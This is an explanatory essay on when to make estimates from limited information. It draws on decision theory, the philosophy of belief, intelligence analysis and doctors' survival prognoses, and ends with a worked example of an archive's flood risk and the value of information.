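# Forecasting from limited information: when an estimate is needed and when it is better not to guess

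## What it means to forecast from limited information

People forecast from limited information when they put a number, a range or a date on something they know little about and cannot yet check. For example, a builder might name a finishing date before opening up the walls, or a doctor might give the odds for a treatment that few patients have tried. Often someone has to decide now, and will rely on some assumption whether or not anyone states it. At other times no decision depends on the estimate, or a better answer will arrive soon enough, and a guess may only mislead the person who makes it and the people who hear it.

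A *forecast* is a statement about a future event that gives a probability, a range or a date, such as "70% chance of rain tomorrow". A *credence* is how strongly a person believes something, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has a credence in rain a little above 0.5, even if she never says so. The forecast a person states can differ from her credence.

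A conversation from 2006 shows how much confusion this causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, published an edited version of the instant-messenger exchange on 21 December under the title "I don't know". It began with a blog post, *You Are Never Entitled to Your Opinion*, in which Robin Hanson (2006) argued that beliefs are about the world rather than the believer, so a person owes his best available estimate and may not retreat even to "I don't know". Yudkowsky's partner in the conversation, whom he calls X, objected that "I don't know" is sometimes better than a best guess, especially with people who will take the guess at face value. As a test, X asked how many apples were on a tree outside that neither of them had ever seen.

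Yudkowsky answered "10 to 1000", and defended the answer with a bet. Suppose X offers him a million dollars against one dollar that the tree has fewer than 20 apples. He argued that because he would take the bet, he has already given that possibility a "nonzero and significant" probability, whether he admits it or not. (His wording leaves it a little unclear who backs which side, but the conclusion follows only if he collects the million when the count is below 20.) Let *p* be his credence that there are fewer than 20 apples. His expected gain in dollars is 1,000,000*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds one in 1,000,001. Taking the bet therefore shows only that *p* is above about one in a million, which is nonzero but hardly significant. To show that *p* is significant, he would have to accept much shorter odds, such as nine dollars against one, which are worth taking only if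 *p* is above one in ten.

Still, the bet supports his main point, that a person who would accept some wagers about the tree and refuse others has at least a rough credence about it. Philosophers have built stricter arguments for credences on the same idea. The bet does not show that the credence is any good. Readers soon objected that the tree might well have no apples at all, and Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed an apple tree in bloom, which is odd because a tree in bloom has flowers, not fruit. His range therefore depended on a premise that X had not supplied and that he had not stated.

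He then conceded to X that what a person says is separate from what the person thinks, because a sentence means whatever the listener takes it to mean. If "10 to 1000" would make somebody think he knew something about the tree, "I don't know" could be the right reply.

### Believing, acting and saying

X and Yudkowsky were arguing about three things at once: what to believe about the tree, what to do if something depended on it, and what to tell another person.

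Hanson wrote in his post that on any question about how things are, "there is always a best estimate". This is hard to fault as a claim about belief, but it doesn't mean that anyone has to work out the estimate. Later in the same conversation, X asked Yudkowsky for the name of a random man outside. Yudkowsky replied that it was probably not "Xpchtl Vaaaaaarax". He supposed that he could build a statistical model of the letters in English names, weighted by frequency, but said that would be a lot of work and did not pursue it. One of Hanson's readers made the related point that when people claim to be entitled to their opinions, they often mean that they may choose which questions to care about.

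In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) treats a guess as the answer to a forced choice between two options, made with the sole aim of answering truly. Her rule is to pick an option in which one's credence is highest. A walker who is 75% confident that the path home is on the left should guess "left". The rule also applies when the guesser thinks both options are almost certainly false. A sensible person who must choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars I see will all be green Toyotas" picks the Toyotas. Such a guess shows which option the guesser considers more likely, but not how likely they consider it.

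The walker's guess also does not determine which path she should take. If both paths are safe and she can turn back, she should go left. If a mistaken left turn ends at an unfenced quarry in the dark, and a mistaken right turn wastes ten minutes, she may do better to go right. Her credence is 75% in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake differ. She cannot avoid acting, since standing at the fork is also an action. Yudkowsky's example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. People who say they don't know whether it works still either sign up or don't, and he expected that most wouldn't.

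Stating an estimate, unlike just having one, involves a listener. X imagined an employee whose boss asks for an estimate, acts on it, loses money and comes back angry. X thought it would be better for the employee to say "I don't know". Yudkowsky agreed that this might keep the employee out of trouble, but he called it a political utterance and denied that it was the rational judgment. The boss has to do something anyway, and his plan will now leave out whatever the employee knew. So even when the employee has a credence that the boss needs, saying "I don't know" may protect the employee but leave the boss less informed.

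Concern for the listener can also be a reason not to give an estimate. In a later thread on "I don't know", one reader imagined being 55% confident of a yes and saying so. The reader would not be surprised if the listener treated this as 75%. The listener would take "I don't know" as roughly 50%, which is 5 points from the speaker's credence instead of 20. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how this particular listener interprets numbers, but the example shows that an accurate report can produce a less accurate belief than a vague one.

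Some evidence suggests that listeners may prefer a narrow estimate even when it is wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked respondents to compare two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Although respondents were told that the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred the narrow range, which excluded it. They were only rating the answers and did not need to use the number. The wide range would have been adequate for someone checking whether a hall with 350 seats could hold one delegate from each country. Still, if ordinary listeners judge this way, speakers have a reason to sound more precise than they are. Yaniv and Foster add that informativeness is rewarded sooner than accuracy, because listeners notice at once whether an estimate is informative but learn only later whether it was accurate.

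In *Good Guesses* (2021), the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern explain guessing as a trade-off between being likely to be right and being specific. In their example, Latif must choose among four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, although it is probably false. But when the question is whether he will go to Yale, the natural guess from the same credences is that he won't. A listener therefore can't tell from "I guess Yale" whether the speaker is 38% or 90% confident. Dorst and Mandelkern also distinguish having a guess from voicing it. Someone could reasonably settle on "one of those four" privately, but it would be a strange reply to a request for a guess. On their view, someone who says "I don't want to guess" opts out of the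 question altogether.

### What "I don't know" usually means

Much of the disagreement over "I don't know" goes away once it is clear what people mean by it. Yudkowsky said that, about the stranger's name, it could be shorthand for knowing nothing *more* than X did. He knew plenty about English names, but so did X. Several readers thought people usually mean that they know nothing that would improve the listener's estimate. One of them applied this to the tree, arguing that if Yudkowsky has no more information than his listener, a listener who shifts toward "10 to 1000" only adds randomness to his own view. Another replied that the answer was not random, because it drew on knowledge of apple trees, and a listener who knew less about them would have learned something. The first is right about listeners who know as much as Yudkowsky, and the second about listeners who know less. "Your guess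 is as good as mine" therefore claims that the listener knows as much as the speaker, which is sometimes false.

The same person may properly say "I don't know" to one questioner and talk at length to another. A reader who had skimmed a medical paper would explain to a layman how shaky that sort of research tends to be. He would say "I don't know" to an expert who asked the same question, because the expert already knows that and wants to hear something new.

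The same reader gave an example in which someone asks him how much a box weighs. He is 95% confident that it weighs between 10 and 50 pounds, but he says "I don't know" because a range that wide is useless for most purposes. Then the questioner explains that he wants to ship the box with a carrier whose limit is 70 pounds. Now the reader can help, because he is at least 95% confident that the box is under the limit. Finally, the questioner mentions that the mafia will kill him if the shipment goes wrong, and the reader answers "the scale's in the bathroom" instead of giving an estimate.

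The box and the reader's credence about its weight stay the same throughout. He declines to answer at first, but answers once the question asks only whether the weight is above or below a threshold and his vague knowledge is enough to tell. He sends the man for the scale instead when a 5% chance of error becomes intolerable and weighing the box takes a minute.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways in which a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between what forecasters judge and what they announce, quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that follows, and value is the benefit that decision-makers get from using the forecasts. A forecaster who privately thinks rain is 55% likely but announces 75% has failed on consistency even if it rains. *What Is a ‘Good’ Estimate?*, a Communications of the ACM column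 on software projects, argues that a quick, rough estimate that leads a firm to cancel an infeasible project may have more value than a slow, expensive one that justifies a marginal project.

Philosophers, too, treat the rules for believing, acting and asserting as separate proposals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the most prominent proposals make knowledge the standard for all three. Someone could accept only the rule for assertion, and would then make no unqualified claims about the apples but still take Yudkowsky's bet.

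### Unavoidable estimates and voluntary guesses

An *unavoidable estimate* is one that a decision depends on and that cannot wait for better evidence. Suppose, for example, that a driver with a broken fuel gauge is passing the last petrol station for fifty miles. Whether she stops or drives on, she is relying on some estimate of how much fuel is left. A *voluntary guess* is an estimate that someone makes or states from little evidence, even though no present decision depends on it or better evidence could arrive in time. An example is guessing over dinner what the neighbours' house sold for when the price will be public next week.

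High stakes alone do not make an estimate unavoidable. The man with the mafia after him has a great deal at stake in the weight of his box, but a guess would still be voluntary because there is a scale in the next room. The guess about the apple tree was also voluntary, since nobody was buying the apples. Yudkowsky's bet attaches a decision to a question that had none. It shows what he would do if he had to choose, but not whether he had any reason to answer before the bet.

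The same distinction applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence, where there is little evidence but many people want dates. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Two common levels are *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which is AI about as able as people at nearly all mental work, and *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. Authors define both terms differently, so two people who each say "AGI by 2040" may be predicting different events. Forecasters often give a *median*, the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late, and an *80% interval*, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A forecaster with a median of 2040 and an 80% interval from 2030 to 2075 gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2030 and another 10% to arrival after 2075 or never. Yudkowsky, who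 was willing to give a range for the apples, later declined to name dates for AGI.

A standard way to check people's estimates is to measure their *calibration*, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A single outcome provides little evidence about calibration. If an estimator gives a project a 20% chance of success and it fails, the estimate may still have been sound. Many answers together, though, can reveal poor calibration. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were 95% confident contained the correct answers. Only 43% of the ranges did, and none of the 43 people was calibrated.

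Calibration measures only the answers people give. Someone who forecasts only fair coin tosses, at 50% each, will have an excellent calibration record without helping anyone. Scoring rules, which turn a record of forecasts into a score, can be set to reward or penalise a refusal to answer. But calibration alone cannot show that a refusal was a mistake, because which questions need an answer depends on what somebody has to decide.

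## Why a decision can force an estimate

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage imagined someone finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Because a rotten egg would ruin the other five, breaking it into the bowl is best only if it is almost certainly good. Throwing it away is best if it is almost certainly rotten. For odds in between, checking the egg is worth having to wash a saucer. A cook who says he has no idea about the egg will still do one of these things. Leaving it on the counter has the same result as throwing it away, because Savage stipulates that an egg left out of the omelette goes to waste.

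The walker at the fork could not avoid choosing, because standing still was one of her options. According to Princeton's *The Will to Believe*, a commentary on an essay by William James, the same is true of any choice between doing something now and not doing it now. Each option is best only if the odds lie in a certain range, so anyone who wants to choose well has to rely on some estimate of the odds, even a rough or unstated one.

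This doesn't show that everyone who makes a choice has an exact probability in mind, or any probability at all. A cook who uses the bowl acts as though the egg were very probably good, but he may just be careless and have no opinion about it. His choice also fits every probability in the range, so an onlooker can't work out an exact credence from it. And sometimes one option is best whatever the odds. A cook with another dozen fresh eggs can throw the doubtful one away without judging whether it's good.

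### Clifford's shipowner and James's forced option

One objection to making an estimate is that thin evidence is a reason to hold no view at all. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He drew this rule from two similar cases. In one, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He wonders whether to pay for an overhaul, but convinces himself that the ship is safe by thinking of its past voyages and trusting in Providence. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, and said he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief.

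Clifford's rule against believing without enough evidence still lets people act on limited information. He wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, partly because they get better evidence by acting and watching the results. Someone who follows the rule can still send a ship to sea, as long as he doesn't tell himself it is sound when he hasn't checked.

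William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that when evidence cannot settle a "genuine option", a person's hopes and fears may settle it. An option, in his terms, is a choice between two hypotheses. It is genuine if it is forced, if both hypotheses strike the chooser as real possibilities, and if a good deal depends on it. An option is forced if there is no way of not choosing. Going out with an umbrella or without one is not forced, he said, because you can stay at home. (The choice among all three is forced, so whether a choice looks avoidable depends partly on how completely someone has listed the alternatives.) James thought that leaving the question open is itself a decision and carries "the same risk of losing the truth". In his example, a man who puts off proposing until he is certain that the woman will prove an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

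James was almost as opposed as Clifford to guessing when we don't have to. He thought that scientific questions are almost never forced, and that even in ordinary life the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none. He asked what difference it made to most people whether they had a theory of the Röntgen rays (X-rays, then a new discovery). He advised them to keep weighing the reasons on such questions.

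James and Clifford would also both expect the shipowner to choose between sailing and repairing. They disagree about how belief relates to action. James held that belief is measured by action, so anyone who forbids a belief also forbids acting on it. Clifford separated the two, at least enough to let a person act on a probability without being convinced. If he is right, the hesitant suitor can propose because his chances are good, without persuading himself of anything.

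Clifford has the stronger argument on forecasting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a ship is sound can act on it without claiming more than the evidence supports. He doesn't need to raise the figure to 1 out of hope before he acts. James could reply that his permission never covered the shipowner, since an inspection would have settled the matter. But Clifford pointed out that even wishing to hold a belief prevents a man from investigating it fairly, and such a man may also be quick to decide that no evidence is available.

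James is more convincing when a belief helps make itself true. He wrote that a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else backs him up. If the passengers all expected the others to rise, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. The passengers' forecasts of what the others will do help determine what they all do, whereas a forecast about an egg or a ship that has already left doesn't affect the outcome.

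### Acting when "we simply do not know"

The argument so far has assumed that there are odds to estimate. John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, denied this for a large class of questions. His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability: "We simply do not know." He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he called the weather only moderately uncertain.

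Keynes said that because people have to act, they behave as if they had listed the possible gains and losses, multiplied each by its probability and added them up. He described three ways they do this. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience justifies. They assume that current prices sum up future prospects correctly. And they copy what everyone else is doing, in the hope that the others know more. Each of these amounts to an estimate, even if the person using it wouldn't call it one. Assuming that the present will last, for example, means forecasting little change. Keynes was describing these habits rather than recommending them, and he thought that opinions with so little basis were liable to collapse without warning.

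An investor who says he has no opinion and keeps his savings in cash has still taken a position on whether the alternatives are worth the risk. Cash earns no interest, so he gives up the interest he could have earned elsewhere. Keynes treated the extra return that people demand before they will part with money as a measure of how much they distrust their own calculations about the future.

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. His job was to answer the kind of question Keynes had in mind. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) sorted the statements in an intelligence estimate by how anyone could know them. Some are plain facts, such as that the Soviet Union has a heavy bomber called the Bison. Others are facts that somebody knows but the CIA does not, such as how many Bisons there are. The rest are things nobody knows, because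 they lie in the future or because the people responsible have not made up their minds. One example was whether Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, would last another two years. For Kent, estimating begins where established fact ends, so a document that kept to the facts would be safe and easy to write but would not be an estimate.

Kent was explaining one of his office's worst failures. On 19 September 1962 the United States Intelligence Board had approved an estimate implying that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the missiles there. Kent admitted a strong temptation in such cases to make no estimate, and to write that the Soviets might do one thing or might do another. He said this protects the analyst but hardly helps a planner who has to prepare for something. He also rejected always predicting the worst, because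 readers either stop listening or get scared and choose a drastically wrong policy.

Kent was right that the planners could not wait, but their need for an answer did not improve the evidence, and he thought that the same kind of evidence would lead to the same kind of mistake again. Scoblic (2018), in *Beacon and Warning*, judges him more harshly, linking his confidence to a belief, common among postwar academics, that the new social sciences had made human behaviour far more predictable. Scoblic calls this hubris. The wording of the estimate was also a problem. The estimate noted the military advantage that missiles would bring and ranked a submarine base as more likely, but the conclusions that Kent reprints gave no probability for either. A planner deciding whether even a small chance of missiles justified more reconnaissance flights would have had to estimate that chance himself.

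### Working out credences from choices

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that people supply such figures all the time. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he remarked that a person who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. He also showed how to measure a credence from what someone does. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road, but could cross the fields to ask a man the way. The wrong road would delay him by 60 minutes, and he would spend at most 15 minutes on asking. He is then indifferent between losing 15 minutes for certain and risking the loss of 60. His credence that he has the wrong road must therefore be 15/60, or 25%, so he is 75% confident of his choice.

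The calculation assumes that each minute matters as much to him as the last, which may be false. Ramsey therefore needed a way to measure how much people value things, again using only their choices. He started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. If she wants one prize more than another, but does not mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails, her credence in heads is one half. Even-chance gambles then provide a scale of value. If she is indifferent between some outcome for certain and an even chance of a better or a worse one, it lies halfway between those two in value, and further gambles can divide the gaps again. With the scale in place, Ramsey could define her credence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between an outcome worth *b* for certain and a gamble that gives her an outcome worth *a* if it rains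 and one worth *c* if it doesn't. Her credence in rain is

(*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

If a gamble is worth 100 to someone when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, and she values it the same as a guaranteed 75, her credence in rain is 0.75.

Savage extended the method to any choice among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, she considers rain more likely. He proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she had assigned each event a single probability and picked the act with the highest expected value.

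Most of the argument is then about the axioms. Savage assumed that she can rank every pair of acts and that her rankings never go in a circle. He also assumed that how much she values a prize doesn't depend on which event brings it, which is doubtful if the prize is an umbrella and the event is rain. The size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. She must also be able to divide the possibilities as finely as she likes, for instance by adding coin tosses. Finally, Savage's sure-thing principle says that if two acts have the same result when some event happens, that result must not affect which act she prefers.

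Circular rankings are hard to defend, because a trader could charge a person who had them for each swap around the circle. Requiring her to rank every possible option is a much stronger demand than ruling out circles. The cook has to choose between the bowl, the saucer and the bin, but that choice only places his credence about the egg within a range. Savage's axioms give an exact figure by requiring the cook to also have preferences among countless other gambles on the egg that nobody will ever offer him.

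### Does it have to be a single number?

The economist Frank Knight had already questioned such numbers in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out a probability, as with dice, or estimate one by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations with no similar cases to count, such as a manufacturer's decision whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer still makes an estimate, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty. A follower of Ramsey would reply that the distinction makes no difference to credences. If the manufacturer would invest on some terms but not on others, he has a credence about his factory just as he has one about a die.

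Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices that don't fit this reply. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and likewise for black. If credences explained these preferences, these people would need a credence below one half that a ball drawn from the second urn is red and also a credence below one half that it is black, but the two have to add up to 1.

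In his other example, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between bets that pay as follows.

| Bet | Red is drawn | Black is drawn | Yellow is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black", and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". On Savage's account, the first preference means that they consider black less likely than red, and the second means that they consider it more likely. Together, the preferences also break the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either single-colour bet and $100 on either combined bet, so yellow should not affect either choice. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he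 pointed out the conflict.

The statistician Howard Raiffa answered that people who avoid the mystery urn are making a mistake. If they tossed a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, their chance of winning would be exactly one half however the urn was filled, so they have no reason to pay more for the 50–50 urn. This is a good reply when the person may choose the colour, but it doesn't help someone who has to bet on black.

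Another response is to keep credences but give up the single number. A person's opinion about the single urn is then a set of probabilities, with the chance of black anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A cautious way to choose with such a set is to judge every bet by its lowest expected payoff. This is about $33 for "red" and $0 for "black". For "black or yellow" it is about $67, and for "red or yellow" about $33. Someone following this rule would make the same choices as Ellsberg's subjects, so they need not have been confused.

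Sets of probabilities also describe some opinions better than a single number does. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather win $100 on a coin toss or $100 if a stranger turns out to be left-handed, divorced and fond of opera. Any other description that leaves her at a loss would work as well. If her credence in the description were exactly one half, adding one cent to either prize would make her prefer that bet. But for most people who are really at a loss, the extra cent makes no difference.

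The philosopher Adam Elga argued against using sets of probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Elga thought that a rational person must choose as if she had an exact probability that the next item is toothpaste, even though it is hard to see how this evidence could support one.

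His reason was a pair of bets. In the bag example, a bet against toothpaste loses $10 if the next item is toothpaste and wins $15 otherwise. A bet on toothpaste wins $15 if the item is toothpaste and loses $10 otherwise. A bookmaker offers her one bet and then immediately the other, and she knows from the start that she will be offered both. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever comes out of the bag, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

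Someone with a single credence *p* in toothpaste won't do that, provided she cares only about the money. She refuses the bet against toothpaste only if *p* is above 0.6, and the bet on toothpaste only if *p* is below 0.4. But if her credences run from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the bet against toothpaste ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of the bet on toothpaste from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If she may refuse any bet that has a negative expected value on some probability in her set, she may refuse both bets and miss a guaranteed $5. Elga considered several stricter rules and objected to them all. Some make her act as if she had a single credence. Others make her decision about the second bet depend on her decision about the first, even though the first decision doesn't affect what the second bet pays.

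Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that a person with a set of credences can still make a sensible series of decisions, and that Elga had assumed too much. The cautious rule might allow this if she looks ahead. If she accepted the bet against toothpaste, she would accept the other too, because together they guarantee her $5, whereas the first alone might have an expected loss. If she refused it, she would refuse the other too and end with nothing. She can foresee this, so she takes both. Her second decision depends on her first, but this is no stranger than buying fire insurance only if you own a house.

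This answers Elga's example, but it does not show that the cautious rule works well everywhere. The rule can lead someone to turn down free information. Whoever is right about the rule, the person in front of the bookmaker has to accept or refuse the bet, with or without an exact credence. A range is enough if every probability in it favours the same option. Otherwise, she needs a narrower range or a rule for choosing, such as caution. An adviser who gives her one exact number may be hiding that second decision from her.

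### Doctors and dying patients

A doctor treating a terminally ill patient can't put off every decision until the outcome is clear. In the United States, a patient qualifies for hospice care, which aims at comfort instead of cure, if a doctor estimates that he has six months or less to live. Until a doctor makes that estimate, the patient continues with his current care.

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, studied how accurate such estimates are. During 130 days in 1996, five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago told them about each new patient, and they telephoned the referring doctor to ask how long the patient had to live. They obtained predictions from 343 doctors for 468 patients whose dates of death they could trace. Half of the patients died within 24 days. The researchers counted a prediction as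 accurate if the patient lived between two-thirds and four-thirds of the predicted time. By that standard, 20% of the predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, the predicted survival was 5.3 times the actual survival. Even when they accepted anything from half to twice the predicted time, only 34% of the predictions were accurate.

The average of 5.3 is high largely because some patients died within days, so even a small error in weeks was large relative to their survival. The medians were closer. According to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, the median prediction in the Chicago study was 77 days, roughly three times the median survival. The longer a doctor had known a patient, the more likely the prediction was to be wrong, but the most experienced quarter of doctors did better than the rest.

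Most of these predictions were wrong about when the patient would die but right about whether the patient qualified for hospice. To apply the hospice rule, doctors only had to judge whether a patient would live longer than 180 days. They predicted survival of 180 days or less for 413 of the 468 patients, and only 38 of the 468 lived longer than that. So at least 375 of the predictions, or 80%, were correct on this question. This somewhat overstates the doctors' accuracy, because they had already decided to refer these patients, and the study can't show how many others they should have referred but didn't.

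Doctors are also not always too optimistic. The review covers 17 studies, with 4,511 predictions in total, in which clinicians predicted a length of time. Most found overestimates, but in one the median prediction was 86 days too short. Zhong and Lynn objected that Christakis and Lamont's definition of accuracy treats a difference between two days and four as a serious error, though a family might not. They looked at a large American study in which doctors instead estimated each patient's chance of surviving two months and six months. The doctors' errors did not lean clearly in either direction when compared with a statistical model's estimates.

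The form of the question may matter too. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to consider patients similar to each of their own and estimate how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% would live. The 102 patients had incurable cancer but were at an earlier stage than the Chicago patients, with a median survival of 12 months. The specialists' ranges were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than estimated for the worst-off 10%. Some of the improvement over Chicago may come from the different patients, but these doctors could also say how unsure they were.

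Many doctors would rather not make predictions. *Attitude and Self-Reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* (Christakis and Iwashyna, 1998) reports survey replies from 697 American specialists in internal medicine. A typical respondent was asked "How long do I have to live?" about ten times a year. About 60% found making predictions stressful, 59% found it difficult, and 44% waited for the patient to ask. They also believed that patients expect too much certainty and might think less of them for a mistake.

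When the researchers in Chicago asked for a prediction, the doctor refused for only 18 of 504 patients. Doctors were less willing to share their estimates with patients. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (2001), Lamont and Christakis asked doctors for their own estimates for 326 cancer patients and what they would say if the patient insisted on an answer. The doctors would give their honest estimate only 37% of the time. Otherwise they would give none, or one they believed to be too high or too low. Most of these doctors had an estimate, but the patient, who had the most to decide, would often not have heard it.

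Treatment aimed at a cure continues until someone decides to stop it, even if the doctor and patient never discuss the prognosis. Doctors told researchers that patients should ideally have three months of hospice care, but the typical patient gets about one. Optimistic forecasts may explain part of the gap, and so may patients' and families' preference to keep hoping. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* quotes Christakis's warning that when doctors can't or won't predict, patients "may die deaths they deplore".

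Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary published with the Chicago study, described one such death. A woman in her sixties with advanced breast cancer came into hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith thought the bleeding was treatable and said so. She did not ask what the woman would want if things went wrong, because she did not want to frighten her. That night the woman went into shock. Staff put a breathing tube down her throat and moved her to intensive care, and her husband was devastated and angry. The next day he and Smith agreed to stop trying to prevent her death. Smith could not have known that the crisis would come that night, but to ask about resuscitation she only needed to think it likely enough to be worth an awkward conversation.

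## How to tell whether an estimate is needed now

A small archive keeps its papers in a basement that may flood this winter. The archivist can rent a dry room upstairs for £10,000 or leave the papers where they are. A flood would do £100,000 of damage. To find out whether she needs an estimate of the flood risk now, she can ask four questions:

1. Does a decision depend on the estimate?
2. Would any credible value change the choice?
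3. Will better evidence arrive before the deadline?
4. What does waiting cost?

The archivist answers yes to the first question, because leaving the papers in the basement is also a choice. If a visitor asks her out of curiosity how likely a flood is, her answer is a voluntary guess. Someone other than the estimator can also make the decision, as when patients had to choose their care based on a doctor's prognosis. But someone must still be able to change the decision. If the archivist has already signed a lease on the room and can't get out of it, an estimate of the flood risk can no longer affect her decision.

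### The threshold probability

To answer the second question, she has to know how high the risk must be before she should switch from one action to the other. This is the *threshold probability*. Let *p* be the probability of a flood, *C* the cost of the room and *L* the damage from a flood. If she leaves the papers in the basement, her expected loss is *pL*. The room costs *C* whatever happens. Renting it is therefore better when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

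*p* > *C*/*L* = 10,000/100,000 = 0.10.

Suppose several engineers inspect the basement and put the risk anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected damage is then between £20,000 and £40,000, which is more than the rent even at the low end, so she should take the room whichever engineer is right. She is still relying on an estimate that the risk is above 0.10, but a more precise one would not change her decision.

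This works only if the range is wide enough to reflect the actual uncertainty. People tend to make their ranges too narrow, as Yaniv and Foster's respondents did. So if the engineers' range had started at 0.11, the archivist should not have treated the question as settled.

The threshold depends on the stakes, not the evidence. If the upstairs room could hold only half the papers by value, renting it would prevent a loss of £50,000, and the threshold would rise to 0.20. *C*/*L* can also be very low. In an example from *The Value of Information in War*, a $25 umbrella protects a $500 suit, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of heavy rain is above 5%.

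### What it is worth to find out

Now suppose the risk of a flood depends on an old drain. The risk is 0.28 if the drain is blocked and 0.02 if it is clear. The archivist thinks the two are equally likely, so her estimate of the flood risk is the average, 0.15. If she has to decide today, she should rent the room, because the room costs £10,000 and doing nothing costs £15,000 on average.

But one of the two possible risks is above the threshold and the other is below it, so it would help her to know which one she faces. If a surveyor can tell her at once, she will rent the room only when the drain is blocked. Half the time she pays £10,000, and half the time she accepts an expected loss of £2,000, so her average cost is £6,000. That is £4,000 less than her lowest expected cost without the surveyor.

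This difference is the *value of information*, or how much better she can expect the decision to turn out if she gets the evidence first. She should hire a surveyor if he charges £1,000, but rent the room without asking him if he charges £5,000.

Suppose the surveyor can't come until 40% of the winter's flood risk has passed. If the drain is blocked, the chance of a flood before he arrives is 0.112, which adds £11,200 to the expected cost, and she then pays £10,000 for the room. If the drain is sound, her expected loss is still £2,000. Waiting would therefore cost £11,600 on average, so she should rent the room today.

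| What the archivist does | Cost if the drain is blocked | Cost if the drain is sound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the room now | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Leaves the papers all winter | £28,000 | £2,000 | £15,000 |
| Hears from the surveyor at once, then decides | £10,000 | £2,000 | £6,000 |
| Waits while 40% of the risk passes, then decides | £21,200 | £2,000 | £11,600 |

She doesn't need the 40% to be exact. Waiting costs £6,000 plus £14,000 times the share of the risk that falls before the surveyor comes, which is less than £10,000 only if that share is below about 29%. She can therefore wait if he is coming next week, but not if he is coming in February.

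These calculations assume that the room is perfectly dry, the surveyor is always right, the rent is the same in midwinter as in autumn, and there is at most one flood. They also include rent for the room even if a flood has already ruined the papers. Leaving out that rent would lower the cost of waiting to £11,040, which is still too much. The largest simplification is that the archivist cares only about the average cost. If losing £100,000 would close the archive for good, she should rent the room at risks well below 0.10.

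Sometimes no better evidence is coming, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued about AI timelines. If the surveyor is booked until spring, the archivist's credence of 0.15 is the best estimate she will have, and she should act on it.

### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal reasoner

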